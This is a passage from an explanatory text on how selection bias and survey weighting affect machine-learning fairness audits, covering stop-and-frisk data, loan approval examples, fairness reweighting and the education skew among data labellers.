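If the deserving members of group a score lower in the data than in the population, and those of group b score higher, no equal-opportunity adjustment based on the data can favour group b in the population, and at least one will harm it. Kallus and Zhou call this condition strong disparate benefit of the doubt.

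This condition often fails because a sensible lender would approve high scorers from both groups. A weaker version requires only that the data overstate group b's scores by more than group a's across the relevant range of cut-offs. A simulation with 100,000 loan applicants met this weaker condition, and as a result every adjusted model with a true positive rate between 58% and 95% in the training data disadvantaged the group that the lender had treated more harshly.

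The group that a fairness adjustment disadvantages can depend on how people were selected into the data. Using real credit card records, Kallus and Zhou removed the tenth of cardholders with the lowest incomes, then adjusted their models for fairness between younger and older people. Over a range of cut-offs, the adjusted models disadvantaged younger people. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, the models disadvantaged older people. An auditor who knows only that poorer people are missing therefore can't tell which group the model disadvantages.

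### Stop-and-frisk in New York

New York City's stop-and-frisk programme allowed police to stop people in public, question them and sometimes search them. Officers stopped about 600,000 people in 2011, and around 90% of the stops produced no evidence of a crime. Kallus and Zhou used records of the stops to train a logistic regression that predicts whether a search would find a weapon, as if the police planned to use the model to decide whom to stop. They then adjusted the model so that it would target the same share of innocent people in every racial group.

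The records include only people whom officers chose to stop. To estimate the model's effect on the whole city, Kallus and Zhou gave each record a weight based on its police precinct and racial group:

weight = (share of the city's residents) / (share of police stops)

The residents' shares came from the 2010 American Community Survey, and the maximum weight was 10. The table shows the share of innocent people the model would wrongly target. Equalised odds is a stricter adjustment that also equalises the share of weapon carriers the model fails to detect.

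| | Equal opportunity, police records | Equal opportunity, city | Equalised odds, police records | Equalised odds, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |

After the equal-opportunity adjustment, the model would still wrongly target 11% of innocent white people and 14% to 20% of innocent people in the other groups. The stricter adjustment reduces these differences but doesn't eliminate them. It also leaves 22% of white weapon carriers undetected, compared with 12% of white Hispanic carriers.

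Within a racial group, the weights vary only by precinct, so the whole change comes from where the police made their stops. If officers had stopped some groups more often than others, but had distributed each group's stops across precincts in proportion to where its members lived, the adjustment would still have worked.

The city figures are estimates, and Kallus and Zhou give no margins of error for them. They also assume that people stopped in a precinct resemble other residents of the same race there in everything else the model uses, including the officer's reasons for suspicion. That is hard to believe because officers used those reasons to choose whom to stop. The study is good evidence that uneven policing across precincts can undo a fairness adjustment, but weaker evidence of how this model would perform on the street.

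The estimator also needs the assumption from the previous section that, among people with the same recorded features, being in the data doesn't depend on the outcome. Pfohl and colleagues work out what happens to a model's scores if this is false. They consider the best possible model for the selected data that includes group membership as a feature.

| Being in the data depends on | The model's scores in the population |
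|---|---|
| Only the features or the group | Correct for every group |
| Only the outcome | Wrong, but a given score means the same in every group |
| The outcome and either the features or the group | A given score may mean different things in different groups |

The last case is the most serious for a fairness audit. It includes the earlier survey in which unemployed people without a degree were especially likely to reply. A test on the selected data can't reveal the problem. Even in the first case, where the scores are correct, error rates can still differ between the survey and the population. This happened with the agency's survey, where the classifier's false negative rate differed by 10 points.

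### Why test with weights before training with them?

Oh and colleagues have written a nine-step guideline for machine learning with survey data, covering data preparation through deployment. It draws on 16 methodological papers, each chosen for contributing to at least one step, though none covers all nine. Ten apply survey methods to training and ten to evaluation, but only three deal with how to split the data and only two with adjusting a model for deployment.

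Surveys often interview people in clusters, such as a few neighbourhoods in each county. If neighbours appear in both the training and test data, a model can learn local quirks that inflate its test score. Under the guideline, each cluster therefore goes entirely into either the training data or the test data.

To show the effect of weights, Oh and colleagues predicted diabetes from age and body mass index in the 2021–2023 round of the US health and nutrition survey. They trained one model with the survey's weights and one without, then tested each in both ways:

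| | Unweighted AUROC | Weighted AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without weights | 0.782 | 0.809 (0.786 to 0.827) |
| Trained with weights | 0.782 | 0.830 (0.815 to 0.845) |

The models trained with and without weights tie on an unweighted test. The model trained with weights scores higher when the test is weighted, though the intervals overlap. A weighted AUROC counts each pair of people, one with diabetes and one without, in proportion to the product of their weights.

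This sample is unbalanced by design, not because people refused to take part. People aged 60 to 79 are 40% of the sample but 27% of adults, so the unweighted data overstate diabetes prevalence, at 14.9% compared with a weighted estimate of 12.1%. The survey's designers supplied the weights, so the example shows how good weights change a test score, but not how well weights estimated for a survey with heavy nonresponse would work.

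Oh and colleagues recommend weighted evaluation if an analyst can make only one change, because it had larger and more consistent effects than weighted training in their experiments. Weighting the test data raised the AUROC of the same logistic regression from 0.743 to 0.775. In cross-validation, weighting the test data raised AUROC by about 0.03, while weighting the training data lowered it by 0.003 to 0.007.

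The cross-validated result is probably the better guide to the effect of weighted training. The unweighted model scored 0.782 in the first experiment but 0.739 in cross-validation with the same settings and random splits, which suggests that the first experiment tested models on records they had trained on.

Weighted evaluation matters because an analyst can't tell whether weighted training helped the population without a test that represents it. A larger change in the score doesn't by itself make weighted evaluation more important, since weighting the test changes the measurement and not the model. Oh and colleagues suggest routinely comparing weighted and unweighted results. If the results agree, the simpler method is enough.

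Kim and colleagues note that a weighted AUROC still slightly overestimates the population value, though by less than the unweighted version. It also doesn't measure errors at a particular cut-off, so a fairness audit needs weighted error rates for each group as well.

Oh and colleagues warn that a model may look fair but perform worse for the majority when it is tested without weights on a survey that oversamples minorities. The survey also oversamples older people and people with low incomes, so the weights vary within each ethnic group, and applying them can change that group's error rates. If it oversampled only by ethnic group, an auditor could detect the worse performance without weights by checking each group separately.

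### An upper limit when some causes of selection are missing

Weighted testing needs population data on every feature that affects both who takes part and how well the model performs. A census might record age and education in detail but give only an average for health or home ownership. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) gives an upper limit on a model's average error in the population when the data are limited in this way.

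Their method starts with the model's error on each record in the sample and multiplies it by two numbers. The first is the ordinary population weight, based on the causes of selection that the population data record fully. The second is a worst-case factor for the remaining causes:

worst-case factor = (how common this kind of record is in the subgroup where it is most common) / (how common it is among all similar people in the sample)

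"Similar" here means having the same values for the fully recorded causes. A kind of record is a combination of the model's features and the outcome. The upper limit is the average of the multiplied errors.

Suppose the auditor knows the population's education mix but not how many people without a degree rent their homes. In the sample, two thirds of them own and one third rent, and the model makes two kinds of mistake:

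| People without a degree | Owners | Renters | Whole sample | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of work, missed | 5% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| In work, flagged | 8% | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Total error | 13% | 22% | 16% | 28% |

The worst-case factor is 2 for the missed cases (20/10) and 1.33 for the needless flags (8/6), which gives a limit of 28%. No population could reach this limit, because even if everyone rented, the error would be only 22%. The method treats everyone as a renter for one kind of mistake and as an owner for the other, so the limit can be much higher than any possible error.

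The limit is valid only under three assumptions. First, given all the causes of selection, being in the sample must not depend on the model's features or the outcome. Second, the sample must overlap with the population. Third, the measure of error must never be negative, which is true of most standard measures.

The auditor also needs at least one fully recorded cause of selection and the population mean and variance of every other candidate cause. A search procedure then identifies the remaining causes by finding which variables help explain the differences between the sample and population averages. The procedure can't select the outcome as a cause, so the method doesn't cover a survey in which employment affects who replies and is also what the model predicts. It also doesn't cover causes that the survey never measured, such as distrust of pollsters.

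Liu and colleagues tested the method on 255,612 participants in All of Us, a US health research programme. They treated these participants as the population, drew skewed samples from them, and trained models to predict illnesses. They chose tasks where the skew did noticeable harm. When selection followed a complex pattern, the limit was above, equal to or only slightly below the true error in 97% of tests. The next best method, weighting on only the fully recorded causes, did so in 82%.

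The comparison favours the new method because the alternatives estimate the true error itself, not an upper limit on it, so their estimates should often be too low. On average, the alternatives were closer to the true error, about 0.01 too low compared with 0.06 too high for the new method. These figures are in log loss, which penalises confident mistakes and is 0.69 for a model that always answers 50%. In 95% of tests, the limit exceeded the true error by no more than 0.17, which is tight enough to be useful but could still make a good model look mediocre.

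To test the limit on real selection, the team used MIMIC-IV, a set of records from a single US hospital, as the sample and All of Us as the population. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, which the team could check, the limit was close to the true loss of performance and more accurate than the alternatives. For deaths in hospital, the limit suggested that performance would fall, but All of Us lacked the data to confirm it. Two checked predictions are limited evidence, and All of Us participants are volunteers, so they may not represent the country.

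The test closest to an opinion poll used a 2024 US political survey as the population. Liu and colleagues drew a skewed sample with too many parents, strong partisans and people who follow the news, then predicted who had voted. The limit was almost exactly right. Matching the averages of the two datasets, a standard survey correction, underestimated the error by 0.03 every time. This was a single task, with a selection pattern the team created.

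Small surveys are a problem for the method. In the All of Us tests, the combined weights were so unequal that they reduced the effective sample size by a factor of about 26. The same factor would reduce the precision of the 579-person Mainz sample to that of about 22 people. Liu and colleagues also found that the limit could be too low when samples were small or selection was strong.

### What an auditor learns from a loose bound

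A low limit is reassuring if the assumptions are plausible, because the model's average error in the population can't be much higher than the limit. A high limit is harder to interpret, because the model may perform badly on people missing from the sample, or it may perform well and the auditor may have too little information to show it. In the home ownership example, the limit would be 28% whether the model's true error in the population was 13% or 22%.

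A high limit can still help the auditor decide which data to look for. If the auditor obtained the share of renters in each education group, home ownership would move from the worst-case factor to the ordinary weight, and the limit would fall to the estimated error. In the All of Us tests, limits generally became slightly tighter as the population data included more causes of selection. When the limit is high and earlier research also suggests a problem, Liu and colleagues advise delaying the model's use and either collecting more representative data or correcting the model.

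Even a low limit on error can be inadequate for a fairness audit, because it applies only to the average over the whole population. If the overall error is at most 12%, the error for a group that makes up 30% of the population could still be as high as 40%. Liu and colleagues leave separate limits for subgroups to future work.

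## Which kinds of unfairness can reweighting repair?

When an audit shows that a model treats two groups differently, the right remedy depends on the cause. Population weights can help if a simple model has learned from the wrong mix of people, and fairness weights can help if biased records make one group look less qualified than it is. Neither adds information about people whom the survey rarely reached or measured badly. If the groups really differ, fairness weights can leave one of them worse off.

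### Two sets of weights for the same data

Suppose the polling firm's 1,000 respondents have all applied for loans, and a bank wants to train a model on the past decisions. Lenders approved 300 of the 600 degree holders (50%) and 80 of the 400 others (20%), for an overall approval rate of 38%.

The population weights are still 0.5 for degree holders and 1.75 for everyone else. The formula for fairness weights comes from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*:

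weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The weight's numerator is the share of people who would be in the group and have the outcome if the two were unrelated. The denominator is the share who actually are in the group and have the outcome. Degree holders are 60% of the sample and 38% of applicants got a loan, so approved degree holders would be 22.8% of the sample if education and approval were unrelated. They are actually 30%, so each gets a weight of 0.228 / 0.30, or 0.76.

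| | Respondents | Population weight | Weighted count | Fairness weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, approved | 300 | 0.5 | 150 | 0.76 | 228 |
| Degree, refused | 300 | 0.5 | 150 | 1.24 | 372 |
| No degree, approved | 80 | 1.75 | 140 | 1.90 | 152 |
| No degree, refused | 320 | 1.75 | 560 | 0.775 | 248 |
| Share with a degree | 60% | | 30% | | 60% |
| Approval rate, degree | 50% | | 50% | | 38% |
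| Approval rate, no degree | 20% | | 20% | | 38% |

Population weights correct the mix of people but don't change either group's approval rate. Fairness weights bring both rates to 38%, but each group's total weight stays at 600 or 400, so the mix doesn't change. Saini describes fairness weights as giving extra influence to members of underrepresented groups who have the desirable outcome. This is true here only because people without a degree, the underrepresented group, also have the lower approval rate. If they had the higher rate, the formula would reduce the weight of those whom lenders approved.

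Fairness weights multiply the odds of approval by 0.76 / 1.24, or 0.61, for every degree holder, and by 1.90 / 0.775, or 2.45, for everyone else. Suppose the model includes education, is flexible enough to learn these odds, and approves anyone whose predicted chance of approval is above 50%. With fairness weights, it would approve degree holders only if their chance in the original data was above 62%, and other people if theirs was above 29%. Fairness weights therefore act like a separate cut-off for each group. Population weights do not have this effect on a model that includes education.

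### What each method assumes about the labels

Population weights correct only the proportions of the groups, so an analyst who uses them alone accepts the recorded outcomes and the rates within each group. Using fairness weights means deciding that the gap between the groups should not carry over into the predictions.

Kamiran and Calders give several reasons for that decision. Employers may have discriminated in the past, so the records reflect prejudice as well as ability. Or survey staff may have applied different standards. If one interviewer diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others and works mostly in Eindhoven, patients there will look unusually anxious. In both cases, the analyst believes the true rates differ less than the recorded ones.

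But the paper also includes a case where the difference may be real. A borrower's ethnicity might help predict repayment because it is related to whether relatives could help in a crisis, which the bank can't observe. Using ethnicity this way would make the predictions more accurate, but it would be illegal. The argument for equal rates in this case is legal and ethical, and doesn't depend on errors in the records.

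The loss in accuracy depends on which of these situations applies. To approve 38% of each group, a model that reproduced every loan decision would have to refuse 72 degree holders it had approved and approve 72 other people it had refused. Those 144 changes would lower its accuracy, measured against the records, by 14.4 percentage points. If the records reflect prejudice, some of the changes may be corrections. Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that insisting on high accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process.

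Real models already make mistakes, so they can lose much less accuracy when the gap is reduced. On UCI Adult, Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree that predicted high incomes for men 16.5 percentage points more often than for women. Removing the sex column barely changed the gap. A related method that duplicates and deletes borderline records instead of weighting them reduced the gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell only from 86.1% to 84.3%. Kamiran and Calders left out the survey weights, so these results describe the sample and not the US population.

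An analyst who needs both corrections should apply the population weights first, then calculate the fairness weights from the weighted data. In the loan example, population weights lower the overall approval rate from 38% to 29%, and fairness weights calculated afterwards bring both groups to 29%. Multiplying the two sets of weights in the table would also make the groups' rates equal, but at 38%, which is too high because the sample has too many graduates.

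*Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) supports this order. It shows that applying a fairness constraint to data weighted for selection produces a classifier that is fair for the population, provided that selection doesn't depend on the outcome among people with the same features. Without the weights, the constraint doesn't guarantee fairness for the population.

### Five causes of a gap between groups

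| Cause | Population weights | Fairness weights |
|---|---|---|
| A simple rule fitted to the wrong mix of people | Can narrow the gap or widen it | Leave the mix unchanged |
| Too few records from one group | Add no records and often add noise | Add no records and often add noise |
| Records biased against one group | Leave the bias in place unless they use features related to it | Can repair it if the true rates are equal |
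| True rates that differ | Leave the rates alone | Equalise predictions partly by missing more cases in the higher-rate group |
| Features that reveal less about one group | Leave the gap | Can only move the errors around |

A real dataset may have several of these problems at once, and the table treats each in isolation.

### The wrong mix and too few records

In the part-time worker example, population weights reversed the decision of a model that had to use one rule for everyone. Such a change favours whichever group is larger in the population. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population but 40% of respondents because the survey deliberately oversampled it. Its members get a weight of 0.25 and everyone else gets 1.5, so an error on a minority member counts one sixth as much as an error on anyone else. If the minority needs a different rule, weighting improves accuracy in the population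 as a whole but makes the model worse for the minority.

Fairness weights can't correct the sample's mix of groups, and they also make estimates for a small group less precise. By Kish's formula, the 400 people without a degree have an effective sample size of 400 within their group under population weights, but only about 333 under fairness weights.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* tested how much adding training data reduces unfairness, using a random forest that predicted high incomes in the UCI Adult dataset. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced the difference between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. But the estimated difference with unlimited data from the same source was still about 4 percentage points.

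### Do representative training sets give fairer classifiers?

Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, tested whether training data that match the population produce fairer models. They used six public datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Outcome to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Law School | 20,454 | Passing the bar exam |
| Lending Club | 124,040 | Repaying a loan |
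| Intensive Care | 48,612 | Recovering in intensive care |
| Texas Salary | 142,981 | Earning at least $75,000 |
| Adult Income | 46,447 | Earning at least $50,000 |
| Community Crime | 1,994 | Low risk of crime |

The groups differed in traits such as race, gender, age and family income, but not education. The team varied one group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total size fixed, often at 2,000 records. They measured the gap between groups in AUROC and, for three of the datasets, also in true positive and true negative rates. The models could not use group membership as a feature.

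Training on more representative data rarely made classifiers fairer. In the intensive care data, adding records from a group usually helped or did not harm that group, but the benefit was often small. At some mix of younger and older patients, the AUROC was the same for both groups. For ethnicity and gender, the same group had better predictions at every mix. In the Adult Income data, changing the mix made little difference until one group was almost absent.

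How the team reached a given mix also mattered. When they selected hospitals to obtain more patients of one gender or ethnicity, instead of drawing from the whole dataset, raising the group's share above its share of the test data made predictions worse for everyone, possibly because those hospitals' patients differed from the rest in other ways. A survey firm that finds its missing respondents in one unusual neighbourhood could have the same problem.

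To explain why a representative mix can be unfair, Borza and colleagues analyse a model with one feature and a separate cut-off for each group. Each label depends on the feature plus random noise, whose standard deviation is σ₀ in one group and σ₁ in the other. With n₀ and n₁ training records, the expected gap in error is

√(2/π) × (σ₀ / √n₀ − σ₁ / √n₁)

The gap is zero when n₀ / n₁ = σ₀² / σ₁², so a group with twice as much noise needs four times as many records. Suppose that group is degree holders. The formula gives these gaps for a sample of 1,000, with σ₀ = 2 for degree holders and σ₁ = 1 for others:

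| Degree holders | Others | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (representative) | 700 | 0.062 |
| 600 (skewed) | 400 | 0.025 |
| 800 | 200 | 0 |

The skewed sample is fairer than the representative one here because the group that is harder to predict has more records. If people without a degree were harder to predict, the representative sample would be fairer.

This theory explains only part of the results. The expected gap shrinks to zero as both groups grow, so the formula covers the error from a misplaced cut-off, not the error that remains with the best possible one. A gap that persists however the groups are mixed probably has another cause, such as a model that is too simple. Consistent with this, the team found that larger tree-based models narrowed the gaps between men and women in the Adult Income data, usually while improving accuracy, although the very largest models had somewhat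 lower AUROC.

Population weights add no records, so they would probably do even less to close gaps that changing the mix of real records did not close.

### When biased records hide qualified people

Suppose that half the people in each education group are good loan candidates, but only 80 of the 320 good candidates without a degree entered the data, alongside 320 poor candidates. These are the same numbers as in the loan table, but here the difference between 50% with a degree and 20% without one is false. Giving each of the 80 a weight of 4 would restore the true rate of 50%.

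Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, work out when corrections like this succeed. They assume that each group has its own best rule, that both rules approve the same share of people, and that a fraction η of people in each group turn out differently from what its rule predicts. They then bias the data against one group, either by keeping only a fraction β of its positive cases or by labeling a fraction ν of them negative.

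Bias of this kind can lead an ordinary learner to reject the whole group. For example, suppose the best rule would approve 300 people, of whom 200 are good candidates and 100 are not. If only a third of the good candidates remain in the biased data, it contains about 67 good candidates and 100 poor ones, so rejecting everyone produces fewer errors on that data than approving them all.

Blum and Stangl's main remedy is to search for the most accurate model that satisfies equal opportunity, measuring both accuracy and fairness on the biased data. This works because the bias removes or mislabels positive cases at random, so the best rule still finds the same share of the remaining positive cases in each group. To satisfy equal opportunity, a model that rejected everyone in the disadvantaged group would also have to reject everyone in the other group, where the data are accurate and the errors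 would greatly lower its measured accuracy.

If r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, and β⁺ and β⁻ are the fractions of its positive and negative cases that stay in the data, the remedy finds the best classifier when both of these hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β⁺(1 − 2ν) − ηβ⁻] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β⁻ − ηβ⁺(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition rules out rejecting everyone, and the second rules out approving everyone. Both hold at any level of bias if the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third. The group has to be small enough for the accurate data from the other group to dominate.

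| Remedy | Positive cases missing | Positive cases mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works | Works | Works |
| Equalised odds | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Works | Works | Fails |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The two successful constraints work only under conditions like those above. Reweighting here means increasing the weight of the disadvantaged group's positive cases until its positive rate matches the other group's. It fails when two biases cancel out in that rate. Suppose a group has 200 good candidates and 600 poor ones, the same proportions as the other group. Two thirds of the poor candidates drop out of the data, and half of the good ones are wrongly labeled negative. The data now have 100 positive and 300 negative labels, so the rate is still 25% and reweighting changes nothing. But because half of the good candidates have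 negative labels, rejecting the whole group fits the data as well as the correct rule does.

Kamiran and Calders' weights would also treat the groups equally in the loan example, but they would bring both approval rates to 38% when the true rate is 50%. For a model that includes education, this would be like requiring a true chance of 62% from everyone. The model would no longer favour degree holders, but it would reject some good candidates in both groups.

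The results also assume unlimited data and bias that doesn't depend on a person's other features. The hardest assumption to check is that the groups have equal true rates. Blum and Stangl give the example of crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. The assumption is less plausible for education and employment, since people with more schooling often have higher employment rates.

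### How fair classifiers cope with injected bias

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested these ideas on one synthetic dataset and four real ones, including UCI Adult. They deleted varying shares of the disadvantaged group's positive and negative cases from the training data, in 100 combinations. Separately, they changed up to 90% of the group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged.

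Most of the nine fairness methods became much less accurate or less fair as the bias increased. Three remained stable: Kamiran and Calders' weights, an adaptive weighting method, and exponentiated gradient, which trains a randomised combination of models under a fairness constraint. The adaptive method comes from *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019). That paper assumes that a biased labeller otherwise tries to be accurate. It finds weights that make training on the biased labels equivalent to training on the true ones.

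A stable method can still be unfair, because it can be equally unfair at every level of bias. The adaptive method and exponentiated gradient generally had smaller gaps in error rates than Kamiran and Calders' weights. Logistic regression with no fairness correction was also reasonably stable, and often fairer than many of the methods designed for fairness.

Sharma and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of a model trained with Kamiran and Calders' weights. With enough data, the model's expected loss on unbiased data is at most about 16/α³ times the lowest possible loss, where α is the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome divided by the size of the largest. In the loan table, α is 80/320, or 0.25, so the limit is 1,024 times the lowest possible loss. Because an error rate can't exceed 100%, this limit is useful only if the best model is wrong less than about 0.1% of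 the time. The experiments are therefore better evidence of stability than the theorem is.

The team deleted cases by group and outcome, which created a kind of bias that these weights can correct. Their results don't show that the weights would work for a survey in which participation also depends on age, health or interest in politics. Calders, who helped develop the weights, later studied which remedy suits which bias. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) compares label bias with selection bias and shows that minimising a fairness measure doesn't always produce the fairest possible distribution.

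### When the groups really differ

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied what fairness weights do when the labels are accurate and one group really has a higher rate of the outcome being predicted, such as an illness. For each of several conditions, they simulated 3,000 datasets, each with 7,000 people for training and 3,000 for testing. In the condition where the weights did the most harm, a minority made up 20% of the population, and 13.5% of its members had the outcome, compared with 10% of the majority.

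With logistic regression, the weights raised the minority's false negative rate from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The majority's rate fell from about 41% to 39%. The gap between the groups narrowed from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but about three quarters of that reduction came from missing more cases in the minority.

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. By these figures, a population of 10,000 would have roughly 16 more missed cases among the 2,000 minority members and 17 fewer among the 8,000 others. A developer who checked only accuracy and the gap between groups would see fairness improve with no apparent downside.

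The cost depends on the size of the group with more cases:

| Group with more cases | Its rate and the other group's | Shift in its log-odds | Rise in its false negative rate | More missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the population | 13.5%, 10% | −0.26 | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% of the population | 13.5%, 10% | −0.16 | 3.6 points | 48 |
| 80% of the population | 10%, 7% | −0.07 | 2.0 points | 20 |

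The shift comes directly from the weights. Within a group, fairness weights multiply every positive case by P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 1 | group) and every negative case by P(Y = 0) / P(Y = 0 | group). Dividing the first factor by the second gives the change in the odds, and taking logarithms gives

shift = logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | group)

where logit p is log(p / (1 − p)). The weights therefore move each group's predictions towards the overall rate. That rate is close to the majority's own, because the majority contributes most of the data, so the minority has to move further.

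In the 20% case, the overall rate is 10.7%. The minority's log-odds fall by 0.26, which multiplies its odds by 0.77. A person with a true risk of 55% gets a prediction of about 48%, just below the 50% cut-off for being flagged. In effect, the minority's cut-off rises to about 57%, while the majority's falls to about 48%. Accuracy barely changes because people near the cut-off are almost as likely to be negative as positive, so removing their flags prevents nearly as many false alarms as it causes missed cases.

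An education skew would change these shifts, because the overall rate depends on the mix of people in the sample. In the loan example, fairness weights based on the raw sample set the cut-offs at 62% for degree holders and 29% for everyone else. After population weighting, the cut-offs would be 71% and 38%. The choice of target population therefore affects individual decisions even when the model already includes education.

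Ionescu and colleagues found the same pattern with six classifiers, including tree-based models and a neural network. The minority's false negative rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The decision tree had almost no gap between the groups until the weights created one of 4.3 points.

The weights helped more when cases were less common in the minority (7%) than in the majority (10%). They lowered the minority's false negative rate by 11.2 points and raised the majority's by only 2.0. Many applications of fairness weights resemble this situation, which may be one reason the weights have a good reputation.

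The result also reverses if the records are wrong. Doctors may be less likely to screen women from ethnic minorities for depression after childbirth, so their recorded rate could be lower than the majority's even if their true rate is higher. Fairness weights would then raise their predicted risk, which could partly correct the underdiagnosis. An analyst can't tell from the records alone whether a group has fewer cases or whether its cases are diagnosed less often.

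The simulations had only two groups, whose other features were the same on average, and the models used group membership as an input. In real data without a group column, the effect would depend on proxies for group membership and could be harder to predict. The study shows how fairness weights can do harm, but not how often they do so in practice.

### When the features reveal less about one group

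Suppose half the people in each education group need help finding work, and a model uses their answer to one question to identify who does. The answer correctly indicates whether a person needs help for 90% of degree holders but only 70% of people without degrees, perhaps because the question was written with conventional careers in mind. Among people who need help, the model misses 10% of those with degrees and 30% of those without.

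Because the groups have the same rate of need, all the fairness weights are 1. Population weights change neither group's errors. The model even satisfies demographic parity, since it flags half of each group. Only a better question would reduce the errors among people without a degree.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* proves that, without more information, a model can equalise error rates in a case like this only by making some predictions worse than they need to be. In the paper's UCI Adult experiment, the model missed 41% of high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs, compared with 16% of high-earning men in those jobs. In other occupations, the rates were 54% for women and 46% for men. The paper suggests that the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that more detailed job categories could help.

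Surveys can also measure a group badly by failing to get complete answers from it. Wang and Singh (2021), in *Analyzing the impact of missing values and selection bias on fairness*, distinguish people who don't take part at all from those who skip individual questions. For example, respondents with less schooling may prefer not to state their education. If an analyst deletes every incomplete record, the sample loses these people and becomes more skewed towards graduates. Their reasons for skipping the question also matter, but an analyst can't tell from the observed answers whether they skipped it because of their education or some other recorded trait.

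Wang and Singh keep records with missing values by treating "missing" as its own category, then reweight or resample the data. They report fairer predictions with similar accuracy. This method keeps some people in the training data who would otherwise be dropped, but it doesn't recover how much schooling they have.

### More respondents, better labels or separate cut-offs

Collecting more data is expensive, so it helps to estimate the benefit in advance. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* recommends training on samples of increasing size and fitting a curve to each group's error:

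error = a × n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of records and c is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. Suppose the curves for two groups imply a gap of 10 percentage points with 1,000 records, 6 points with 10,000 and 4 points with unlimited data. If the part above 4 points keeps shrinking at the same rate, 100,000 records would reduce the gap only to about 4.7 points. Money would then probably be better spent on improving the questions than on more interviews. The forecast assumes that new respondents resemble the existing ones, so it doesn't cover people who refuse to take part.

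Better labels are most valuable when the analyst doesn't know whether a difference between groups is real. A clinic could screen a random sample of patients from each group, whether or not a doctor had suspected depression. Fairness weights would have a sound basis if the true rates were equal, and if they differed, the clinic would know which group the weights might harm. Even a small random sample could be more informative than thousands of ordinary records, because those records depend on who was screened in the past.

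When the labels are reliable and the aim is to equalise missed cases, setting a separate cut-off for each group is more direct than reweighting. In the simulation by Ionescu and colleagues, the majority began with the higher false negative rate, about 41%. Lowering only the majority's cut-off until its false negative rate reached 30.7% would have closed the gap without missing any more cases in the minority, but it would have caused more false alarms in the majority. Ionescu and colleagues suggest group-specific cut-offs as an alternative but did not test them.

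Using separate cut-offs for each group requires the model's user to know each person's group and to treat people with the same score differently. Kamiran and Calders avoid using the sensitive trait for individual decisions, partly because of legal liability. Weights need the trait only during training. Cut-offs chosen on a skewed sample can also leave some unfairness in the population.

A small group may have too few cases to set its cut-off accurately. Each simulated test set had about 600 minority members, roughly 81 of them positive. With so few positive cases, the standard error of the minority's false negative rate is about 5 percentage points, almost as large as the harm that Ionescu and colleagues detected by averaging over 3,000 datasets.

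## Does reweighting work when the skew lies in the people who label the data?

Labelling is a kind of survey, with the labellers as respondents. If their education affects their judgements, a pool with too many graduates will skew the labels the model learns as correct.

Suppose 40% of degree holders and 60% of other people find a certain comment offensive. If 60% of the labellers have a degree, as in the polling example, 48% of them will call the comment offensive. In the population, where 30% have a degree, the figure is 54%, so the labellers' majority verdict differs from the population's. Weighting labellers with a degree by 0.5 and the others by 1.75 would correct this.

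In the part-time work example, giving the model an education column made weights unnecessary. That doesn't work here because a new comment has no labeller, so there is no education level to put in the column.

### Who labels the data?

Graduates make up a large share of many participant pools. About 65% of the 992 participants in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, had a degree, and 13% were unemployed and looking for work. Nearly 65% of the 115 people who judged texts for *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) also had a degree.

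Some of the skew among people who label data is deliberate. The 46 contractors who graded documents for *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) all had at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant subject. If a model is meant to reproduce expert judgement, the target population is experts, so weighting the graders to resemble the general public would be a mistake.

Balancing a pool on other traits doesn't necessarily balance it on education. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected 45,000 labels from 1,484 people in samples that matched the US population on sex, age and race. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports that 171 of the 256 people who rated offensiveness (67%) were college-educated. Only about a third of US adults have a four-year degree, although the paper may define "college-educated" more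 broadly. In a pool of online volunteers that it also describes, only 29% were college-educated, so analysts need to check each pool separately.

Two of the largest recent collections of opinions about chatbots do not balance for education. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) asked 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models, weighted the results by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and left education to future work. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) published 233,319 comparisons from five countries, with labellers balanced on age, gender and ethnicity.

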